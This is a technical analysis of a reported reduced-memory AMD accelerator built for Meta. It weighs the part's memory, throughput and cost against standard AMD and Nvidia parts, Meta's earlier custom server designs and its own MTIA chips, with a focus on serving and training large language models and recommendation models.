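### One model on three sizes of accelerator

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which occupy 356 GB at 4.25 bits each. The table gives the smallest group of accelerators that can hold them with 10% of their memory set aside for other working data. It includes the 288 GB size because AMD now sells the MI450X with that much memory.

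| | 144 GB (custom part) | 288 GB | 432 GB (standard part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accelerators | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Their total memory | 432 GB | 576 GB | 432 GB |
| Left for the cache | 32 GB | 162 GB | 32 GB |
| Conversations of 8,192 tokens | 112 | 562 | 112 |
| Conversations of 140,000 tokens | 6 | 32 | 6 |

Three custom accelerators can serve this model with as much memory left for caches as one standard accelerator. Two custom accelerators match the standard one's computing power but cannot hold the model.

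According to AMD, an operator can already use half of an MI455X as a separate partition with 216 GB of memory. Meta's custom part reportedly has as many compute dies as that half but only 144 GB, two-thirds as much memory.

The result is similar for a larger model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Its trillion parameters take up 531 GB at 4.25 bits each. It needs two standard parts, three 288 GB parts or five custom ones. Four custom parts would match the arithmetic throughput of two standard parts, but they fall about 13 GB short on memory.

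The table does not account for communication between accelerators. Three accelerators running DeepSeek-R1 together exchange partial results at every layer, and each exchange delays the next token.

### A rack of 72

Large operators rarely run a model on the minimum number of accelerators. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts in most layers, of which each token uses only a few, and an operator can spread these experts across many accelerators. Shan and colleagues calculate that using 64 accelerators instead of eight reduces the number of experts each must hold from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for the cache. They cite Nvidia's report that the related DeepSeek-V3.2 produced up to 2.28 times as many output tokens per GPU when its experts were spread over 16 or 32 GPUs instead of four or eight. The technique is especially useful on a chip with little memory, because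 the weights would otherwise take up a larger share of that memory.

The next table compares three scale-up domains of 72 accelerators. The Vera Rubin figures come from NVIDIA and from the specifications that Wccftech reproduced, and the total link bandwidth for Helios comes from Jon Peddie Research. The last row assumes that each accelerator holds its share of DeepSeek-R1's experts and a full copy of the rest of the model, for a total of about 14 GB per accelerator.

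| 72 accelerators | Custom Meta part (inferred) | Standard MI455X | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 10.4 TB | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 840 TB/s | 1,680 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |
| Peak arithmetic at 8 bits | 720 PFLOPS | 1,440 PFLOPS | 1,260 PFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic at 4 bits | 1,450 PFLOPS | 2,900 PFLOPS | 3,600 PFLOPS |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 77 to 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
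| CPU memory | 18 TB | 18 TB | 54 TB |
| DeepSeek-R1 conversations of 140,000 tokens | about 1,700 | about 5,500 | about 3,600 |

Besides having less memory and 8-bit throughput than Vera Rubin, the custom rack has 53% of its memory bandwidth and 40% of its 4-bit throughput. The 4-bit comparison uses the 3,600 PFLOPS that Nvidia quotes for inference; for training, Nvidia quotes 2,520. A lab choosing between the two racks for language models would have good reason to pick Rubin, which TBD Lab reportedly prefers.

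The loss of memory reduces the number of conversations more than it reduces total speed. In each round, which generates one token for every conversation, an accelerator has to read the model's weights and all the caches it holds. With its memory full, the custom part would take about 11 milliseconds per round at 11.7 TB/s, the best estimate of its bandwidth, and the standard part would take 17. The custom rack could therefore generate at most 152,000 tokens per second, or 46% of the standard rack's maximum of 329,000. Sometimes arithmetic rather than bandwidth limits speed, but the custom part also has half the standard part's arithmetic capacity.

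Meta's rack would also use less electricity. If it draws 60% as much power as a standard rack, as in the earlier example, it would generate 77% as many tokens per unit of energy. That is a serious disadvantage for a company short of power, but a much smaller one than the cut in memory would lead one to expect.

Memory matters more when conversations pause, because an agent's cache occupies memory while it waits for a program to finish or a person to reply, which may take minutes. With unlimited memory, 99.2% of the median request's prompt in the SemiAnalysis recordings would already be in the cache, so the accelerator would process roughly 1,100 new tokens instead of 140,000. A rack with little memory has to discard idle caches sooner and process the full prompt again when the agent returns.

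Operators can move idle caches to CPU memory instead. The 18 TB in the Helios reference design would hold about 3,700 more of these conversations, whichever accelerator Meta uses. AMD gives the MI455X's link to the CPU a peak of 256 GB/s across both directions, so a 4.9 GB cache would take around 40 milliseconds to return if the custom part keeps the full link. This would recover much of the lost capacity for agents, but Shan and colleagues wrote in July that AMD's inference engine, ATOM, still could not store caches in CPU memory. They also report that AMD dropped a plan to attach up to 1 TB of slower memory to each accelerator, probably because of the memory shortage. The slower memory would have helped the custom part more than any other version.

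ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026) gives larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous requests as the reasons to choose the MI455X for its extra memory. Model size matters least of the three on a 72-accelerator rack. DeepSeek-R1's weights would take up about a tenth of the custom rack's memory, even counting repeated copies.

Communication between accelerators is harder to judge. For each token, DeepSeek-R1 sends 7,168 numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers and collects the results. With one byte per number sent and two per number returned, this is about 10 MB per token. An accelerator generating 10,000 tokens per second would need around 100 GB/s of link bandwidth. The standard part has 1,800 GB/s in each direction, and even the smaller switches reported for Meta's rack would allow about 530 GB/s. Bandwidth should suffice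 for generation, but each token is still delayed by 116 exchanges in sequence. In July, Shan and colleagues found no software that could spread experts widely on Helios hardware. This would be a bigger problem for Meta's accelerator because it has less memory.

### AMD's DeepSeek-R1 benchmark

In November 2026 AMD published a figure of 21,333 tokens per second per GPU for the MI455X running DeepSeek-R1. According to Peddie, AMD ran the test in its own laboratory in October, following the "Offline" rules of MLPerf Inference, the industry's standard benchmark for running trained models, but did not submit the result to MLPerf. AMD compared the figure with Nvidia's official Vera Rubin entry in version 6.1 of the benchmark. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that this round was the first to include Vera Rubin. AMD claims an advantage of up to 30%, which implies roughly 16,400 tokens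 per second for Rubin.

Offline tests measure total output when the system has all its requests from the start and no user is waiting. Live services are slower. Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown*, which covers the 2025 round, lists Nvidia's record for the same model as 5,842 tokens per second per GPU offline but 2,907 under the "Server" rules, which require prompt answers to requests that arrive over time.

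The custom part has half the MI455X's computing silicon and probably half its bandwidth, so halving AMD's MI455X result gives a rough estimate of 10,700 tokens per second, or 65% of the Rubin figure. The real number could be lower, because offline throughput depends on processing many requests together and fewer fit in the smaller memory. Slower links in Meta's rack would reduce it further. Faster HBM4 in the custom part could raise it if memory bandwidth limited the MI455X in AMD's test.

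AMD also advertises up to 30% better performance per dollar than competing systems. That figure comes from AMD's July estimates for the standard Helios rack running a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking, at projected hourly prices. It does not cover the price or speed of Meta's version.

### Memory in training

Training needs gradients, an optimizer state and activations as well as the weights. Gradients record how each parameter should change. The optimizer state holds a more precise copy of each parameter and running averages of its past gradients. In a common recipe, everything except the activations comes to 16 bytes per parameter:

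- weights: 2 bytes
- gradients: 2 bytes
- optimizer state: 12 bytes

For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, this comes to 10.7 TB before activations. That is slightly more than the memory capacity of a rack of the custom parts, about half that of a Vera Rubin rack and about a third that of a standard Helios rack.

A large training run uses many racks, though, and engineers can divide all this data among them. Over 2,048 accelerators, the 10.7 TB comes to 5.2 GB each. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s with 80 GB each, so 144 GB is enough to train a model of this kind. DeepSeek's engineers had to work hard to save memory and reduce communication, and Meta's would have to do some of the same work on the custom accelerator.

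Activations are the more persistent problem, as they were for Meta's recommendation models. Discarding and recalculating them saves memory, but repeating the whole forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic. Smaller batches also save memory, but they leave the processor less busy.

The custom part also needs more communication for the same amount of training. A job that takes 36 standard parts, half a Helios rack, would take all 72 custom parts in Meta's version of the rack. A job that fills a standard rack would need two of Meta's racks and would send some of its traffic over the slower scale-out network. Under the earlier power assumptions, a gigawatt of custom parts would have 83% of the arithmetic capacity and 56% of the memory of a gigawatt of standard parts. A training run limited by arithmetic would therefore run at least 17% slower on the same electricity, and slower still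 if it had to recalculate activations or wait for the network.

### Separating prompts from generation

Lower-memory accelerators may be better used for processing prompts, with other accelerators handling generation. Processing a prompt uses each weight for many tokens at once, so arithmetic usually limits its speed. Generation reads the weights and caches again for every new token, so it depends more on memory. Many operators now run the two stages on separate accelerators and choose the number of each to suit their traffic.

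The accelerators that process the prompts have to send the finished cache to those that generate the answers. DeepSeek-R1's cache for 8,192 tokens is 290 MB, which would take about 3 milliseconds to send over one of AMD's 800-gigabit network cards. The cache for a 140,000-token prompt would take about 50 milliseconds, which is short compared with the time needed to process a new prompt of that length.

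In SemiAnalysis's tests on AMD hardware, Shan and colleagues found that split configurations often did worse than a single server, or only slightly better. For DeepSeek-R1, however, one split configuration produced two to three times the throughput at the same response speed. These tests used the older MI355X, and the software has been improving quickly, so they are a poor guide to how Helios will perform in 2027.

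Custom parts could process prompts while standard parts generate the answers. The smaller memory would matter less there, because each prompt's cache needs to stay on the custom part only until it has been transferred to a standard one. But the custom part is not especially economical for processing prompts. Its bandwidth has probably fallen only in proportion to its compute, so Meta would still be paying for fast HBM4 that this stage uses lightly.

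Demand for prompt processing also depends on how well the operator preserves caches. If 99% of an agent's next prompt is already in memory, little prompt work remains, and the operator needs more room for caches instead. A fleet that frequently discards caches has much more prompt work for custom parts, but it wastes computation by repeating earlier work.

A newer method divides the work within generation. The attention layers need the caches, while the feed-forward layers, which include the experts, need only weights. Custom parts could run the experts and leave attention to accelerators with more memory. In 2026 Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a chip for the feed-forward work that uses fast memory on the processor. Shan and colleagues write that the method is worthwhile only with rack-scale links, so the method's value to Meta depends on whether the custom part kept its input/output.

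AMD is pursuing a related idea with the chipmaker Cerebras, splitting prompt processing and generation between the two companies' hardware to produce very fast responses. Neither AMD nor Meta has described such a role for Meta's custom GPU.

### What other model developers are buying

Anthropic's 2-gigawatt purchase is the clearest example of a language-model company choosing AMD's full-size accelerator. AMD says Anthropic already uses the 288 GB MI355X. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the new capacity would be used to train and serve its Claude models. AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so performance may not have been the only reason for the deal.

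Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, AMD lists Oracle as a buyer of 50,000 Instinct GPUs in 2026 and more later, and Microsoft as bringing Helios to its Azure cloud. Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's racks. In that case, demand from model developers would be larger than the amount in their own contracts.

These purchases suggest that developers who train and serve large models want the bigger memory, or at least will pay for it. They are weaker evidence that these developers would reject a chip like Meta's at a lower price, because AMD has not publicly offered them one.

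## Comparable hardware decisions at Meta and AMD

Meta has previously altered a supplier's AI system to get more CPU per accelerator. Ma and colleagues consider that system, which they call Ariel, an expensive mistake that Meta is repeating with AMD. Meta's own chips and AMD's MI450X are less obvious comparisons but more direct tests of the reasoning behind the cut-down design.

### Ariel

Ariel is Meta's version of Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin. A standard GB200 board carries one Grace CPU and two B200 GPUs, and 36 boards make up a 72-GPU rack called the NVL72. Meta left one GPU off every board, so each Grace CPU had one B200. This halved the number of GPUs per rack, so Meta needed two racks, with their switches cabled together, to link 72 GPUs into one scale-up domain.

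Ma and colleagues write that Meta chose the design partly because ranking models needed more CPU processing and the memory attached to the extra Grace chips had room for embedding tables. Meta's engineers also distrusted the NVL72's backplane, the copper hub that connects all 72 GPUs, and expected a rack of 36 to be more stable. They were wrong, because the backplane matured while the cables between the racks caused reliability problems and added a hop to the path between GPUs.

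Meta's public name for the system is Catalina. In *Meta’s Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Meta engineers Arnold and Bowman (2025) confirm that it has 72 Grace CPUs instead of 36 and 34.6 TB of CPU memory instead of 17.3 TB. They are much vaguer about the purpose. A slide headed "Why Customize?" has two labels, "Physical Infrastructure" and "Models", and the text of the slides never mentions recommendation. Mujtaba, in *Meta’s Catalina Pod AI System Couples NVIDIA’s Blackwell GB200 NVL72*, reports that Meta presented the additional CPUs and memory as the benefit of using two racks. When Meta unveiled Catalina in October 2024, TechPowerUp (2024) described it as modular and adaptable and discussed it alongside the training of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model.

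Meta therefore confirms that it built Ariel, but not that it built it for recommendation. There is some evidence for that motive in Andromeda, Meta's ad-retrieval system, which runs on Grace Hopper hardware that also pairs one CPU with one GPU. Ariel thus kept a ratio that Meta was already using for ads.

The "Physical Infrastructure" label suggests that part of the extra cost may have gone toward easier installation, a benefit Ma and colleagues leave out. Meta wanted to put Catalina in existing buildings designed for air cooling, so it placed cabinets beside the racks to cool the liquid. Each rack can draw up to 93.5 kilowatts, and spreading 72 GPUs over two racks puts less heat in each one.

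### What Ariel cost

Ma and colleagues calculate that Ariel's total cost of ownership was 14% higher than the standard GB200 system's, and write that the decision cost Meta billions of dollars. They do not show the calculation or give the size of the fleet. For the extra 14% to reach $2 billion, the equivalent standard systems would have had to cost about $14 billion over their working lives, which is plausible for a company with Meta's budget.

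The extra money could still have been well spent if each GPU did much more ranking work with a CPU to itself. The break-even formula for the custom AMD part works for Ariel too. If Ariel did a fraction *g* more ranking work than the standard system and the same amount of language-model work, it would pay for itself when ranking took up a large enough share *r* of the fleet's time:

r > 0.14 / g

If the extra CPUs raised ranking output by 30%, Ariel would break even when the fleet spent 47% of its time on ranking. If they raised it by 20%, the fleet would need to spend 70% of its time on ranking. Below a 14% gain, Ariel would lose money even if the fleet ran only ranking. Meta has not published the gain or the share of time spent on ranking, so outsiders cannot check whether the design was a mistake.

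Ma and colleagues understand that Meta's entire GB200 fleet used the Ariel design. This left Meta's language-model teams paying for CPUs and memory they did not need. If Meta had bought Ariel for ranking and standard racks for language models, any gain above 14% would have justified the ranking purchase. Meta's expensive error may have been ordering one specialized design for everyone. Zuckerberg's reported instruction that every system must serve the whole business would not prevent that error and might encourage it.

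Meta returned to the normal configuration for the next system, the GB300. According to Ma and colleagues, the two-rack layout disappeared for all buyers with the GB300, so Meta may have given up the extra CPUs partly because it could no longer get the layout that went with them. The change doesn't necessarily mean that Ariel had failed.

The timing also makes it harder to accuse Meta of ignoring a lesson. Meta had designed Catalina by October 2024, and its recommendation teams probably chose the AMD part in 2025 at the latest, possibly before Meta had much experience running Ariel.

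### How the AMD part differs from Ariel

Meta raised the CPU's share of both systems. It kept Nvidia's full GPU and bought more CPUs for Ariel, while for the AMD system it reportedly kept the number of CPUs and halved the accelerator. The table compares the two changes, assuming that Meta's Helios rack holds 72 accelerators and 1 TB of memory per CPU.

| For 72 accelerators | Standard GB200 | Ariel | Standard Helios | Meta's Helios (inferred) |
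|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 36 | 72 | 18 | 18 |
| CPU memory | 17.3 TB | 34.6 TB | 18 TB | 18 TB |
| HBM | 13.4 TB | 13.4 TB | 31.1 TB | 10.4 TB |
| CPU memory per TB of HBM | 1.3 TB | 2.6 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.7 TB |
| Arithmetic, relative to standard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Racks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lifetime cost, relative to standard | 100% | 114% | 100% | Unknown, probably lower |

Ariel doubled the CPU memory available to each GPU, from 240 GB to 480 GB. In Helios, each accelerator's share is 250 GB with either AMD part. The custom part therefore adds no room for embedding tables unless Meta buys more racks. The existing CPU memory is larger only relative to the accelerator, so the argument for Ariel only partly applies to the custom part.

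The custom part should avoid Ariel's cabling problem because it does not need a second rack to reach 72 accelerators. Meta also has more influence over the Helios rack than it had over Nvidia's, because AMD based Helios on Meta's own rack standard. TechRadar's *A secret AMD Christmas tree?* reports that Meta showed its own version of Helios, with different power and networking, at the 2025 summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. So Meta was adapting the rack months before it announced its agreement with AMD.

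Ariel did the same language-model work as a standard system at 114% of the cost, or about 12% less work per dollar. If the custom AMD part costs 80% as much as the standard one and does 40% of the language-model work, Meta gets 50% less work per dollar, so moving it to language models would be much more wasteful than using Ariel for them. But the custom part could save money on ranking without doing any more of it than a standard part, as Tom's Hardware expects. Ariel always cost more, so it could pay off only by doing more ranking work.

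### Grand Teton

Ma and colleagues make a similar complaint about Grand Teton, Meta's server for Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Meta added a tray with four Broadcom switches, 16 solid-state drives and eight network cards. It wanted the drives to store checkpoints, the saved copies from which a training run can restart after a failure. It also expected the server to be easier to maintain and compatible with network cards from Nvidia's competitors.

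According to Ma and colleagues, the model teams used much less storage than Meta had expected, technicians could not service the switches, and Meta's software still depended on Nvidia's networking. Meta eventually cancelled the design. Its reasons are public only through Ma and colleagues, who are critical of the design and make an arithmetic mistake that counts against it. They argue that a simpler server without the switches would have had 32 data lanes left for eight drives. But the network and management connections they list would take up 148 lanes. They say the Intel host CPU has 80 lanes, so even two such CPUs would leave only 12, enough for three drives. The switches therefore added more storage than Ma and colleagues allow, although this matters little if the model teams did not need it.

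Grand Teton shows the risk of buying hardware for a need that engineers have only predicted. Predicting a need for recommendation hardware is safer than predicting one for checkpoint storage because Meta already runs so much recommendation work, although its recommendation models are changing.

Two failures chosen by a critic cannot show how often Meta's custom designs succeed. At least one other custom order, the Grace Hopper configuration for Andromeda, seems to have been useful, and in that case Meta asked its supplier for more memory.

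### Meta's own chips

Meta also designs accelerators with Broadcom, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator). According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), the company has deployed hundreds of thousands of them and planned four new generations for 2026 and 2027. The table lists the purposes and status Meta gave in March 2026, the specifications from The Decoder, and the inferred figures for the custom AMD part.

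| Chip | Main purpose | Status in March 2026 | HBM | Memory bandwidth | 8-bit arithmetic | Scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production | 216 GB | 6.1 TB/s | 1.2 PFLOPS | 16 |
| MTIA 400 | General | Lab tests finished | 288 GB | 9.2 TB/s | 6 PFLOPS | 72 |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 | 288 GB | 18.4 TB/s | 7 PFLOPS | 72 |
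| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Mass deployment planned for 2027 | 384 to 512 GB | 27.6 TB/s | 10 PFLOPS | 72 |
| Custom AMD part (inferred) | Recommendation, reportedly | Planned | 144 GB | 11.7 TB/s | 10 PFLOPS | 72 |

The MTIA 300 is the closest comparison because Meta designed it for recommendation from the start. It was the first MTIA chip with HBM, while earlier ones used ordinary memory outside the processor (xpu.pub, 2026). It has 180 GB of memory and 5.1 TB/s of bandwidth per PFLOPS of 8-bit arithmetic. The standard MI455X has much less per PFLOPS, about 22 GB and 1.2 TB/s, and the custom part would reduce the memory further to 14 GB while keeping the bandwidth at 1.2 TB/s.

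These ratios exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the MTIA 300 has very low compute throughput for a 2026 accelerator. But it has 216 GB of HBM, 50% more than the custom part would have, with about an eighth of the compute throughput. This is good evidence against the idea that recommendation chips generally need less HBM. It is weaker evidence about live ranking, which needs less memory than training.

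The two designs are more alike in their links. The MTIA 300 has network controllers inside the package, and each of its two chiplets has six 800-gigabit connections. Together these carry 1.2 TB/s in each direction, with 1 TB/s going to the other 15 chips in the scale-up domain and 0.2 TB/s to the wider network. Meta gave the chip extra bandwidth to the wider network because its scale-up domain is small and recommendation workloads need it. If the custom AMD part keeps its full links, it will be closer to Meta's design in this respect than the standard part is.

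Meta's later chips are less specialized for recommendation. The MTIA 400 supports both ranking and generative AI, and Meta optimized the 450 and 500 for generative AI, though they can still run ranking. Meta explains that engineers design chips for the workloads they expect, but by the time a chip is in production, often two years later, "those workloads may have shifted substantially." Meta's response is to release a new chip roughly every six months and use the same rack for the last three. With AMD, Meta would have to buy a gigawatt of the custom chips before it could change the design in a later part of the agreement.

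In the same article, Meta also writes that chipmakers usually build GPUs for the largest training runs, and that using them for other work is often less cost-effective. A custom, cut-down GPU is a reasonable response, provided that the designers remove what the other work does not need.

### Why Meta might want AMD as well

The custom chip would be much faster at recommendation than the MTIA 300, with about eight times the 8-bit arithmetic throughput and nearly twice the memory bandwidth. Meta's newer ranking models need that throughput for attention. In 2025, when the recommendation teams probably made their choice, AMD may have looked like the only supplier willing to build them a chip of this size with a high CPU share.

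The MTIA 400 has since narrowed the gap. The custom AMD chip would have 67% more 8-bit arithmetic throughput and 27% more bandwidth, but only half the memory. Meta can also run language models on the MTIA 400 with a less severe memory shortage. By 2027 the two chips will be suited to much of the same work, and Meta has not explained how it would divide that work between them.

Supply is a simpler reason to buy from AMD. Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) describes MTIA as part of an effort to diversify Meta's hardware, rely less on outside chipmakers and cut costs. It also says Meta will keep buying from other companies. Meta's software can run its production models on both GPUs and MTIA, so Meta can shift work between them if one supplier falls behind.

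Setbacks in Meta's chip programme make such insurance valuable. Ma and colleagues report that Meta cancelled Olympus, a planned chip with a more GPU-like design, because the hardware was too ambitious and the software was far from ready. Meta kept its existing architecture through the MTIA 600, and it does not expect to send Olympus's successor, Phoebe, for manufacture until 2028.

All of this explains why Meta would want AMD accelerators, but not why it would want smaller ones. The standard MI455X would provide the same protection against delays and could do more kinds of work.

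### AMD's MI450X

AMD introduced the MI450X in November 2026, reducing the memory of a Helios accelerator to 288 GB without halving the processor. Peddie and ServerNews report that the MI450X keeps the MI455X's links to other accelerators and to the wider network.

Two of Meta's custom parts would add up to almost exactly one MI450X, so a comparison with the MI450X can separate the effects of Meta's changes. The comparison below uses the 40.3 PFLOPS that AMD lists for the MI455X.

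| | One MI450X | Two custom Meta parts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic at 4 bits | 40.3 PFLOPS | 40.3 PFLOPS |
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory stacks | Eight 12-Hi | Twelve 8-Hi |
| Total memory layers | 96 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s (best estimate) |
| Accelerator positions in the rack | 1 | 2 |
| Share of a CPU in Helios | One quarter | One half |

The HBM shortage is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the custom part, because both designs use the same number of memory layers for the same amount of arithmetic, a third fewer than the MI455X. The custom part still has a larger share of the CPU and, if AMD kept them, extra links. It can also use slower and probably cheaper memory because it has more stacks, but Meta has to connect and house twice as many accelerators.

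The MI450X would also be much easier to use for language models. It matches Nvidia's Rubin in memory capacity and slightly exceeds it in bandwidth, so TBD Lab's reported objection to the custom rack would largely not apply to it.

Meta could get the higher CPU share without a custom chip by leaving half the accelerator positions empty, as it did with Ariel. A Helios rack with 36 MI450Xs and 18 CPUs would have the same arithmetic, memory and CPU share as a rack of 72 custom parts. If Meta's needs changed, it could fill the empty positions or move the accelerators elsewhere. The drawbacks are a smaller scale-up domain, the expense of faster memory and, if the custom part has full links, half the total link bandwidth. Neither company has described such a rack.

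The MI450X's appeal depends on a lower price, which is still unknown. Peddie expects it to reduce capital costs for work that fits in 288 GB, but he notes that AMD's product page gives no price or availability date. AMD has also not disclosed a first shipment. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said the wider range lets buyers match memory and numerical precision to their work. AMD evidently expects demand for less memory, but it has not offered a half-size processor to its customers in general.

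AMD announced the MI450X long after Meta's recommendation teams reportedly made their choice, so it may not have been an option for them. It could be an option for the five gigawatts that Meta has not yet committed to buying.
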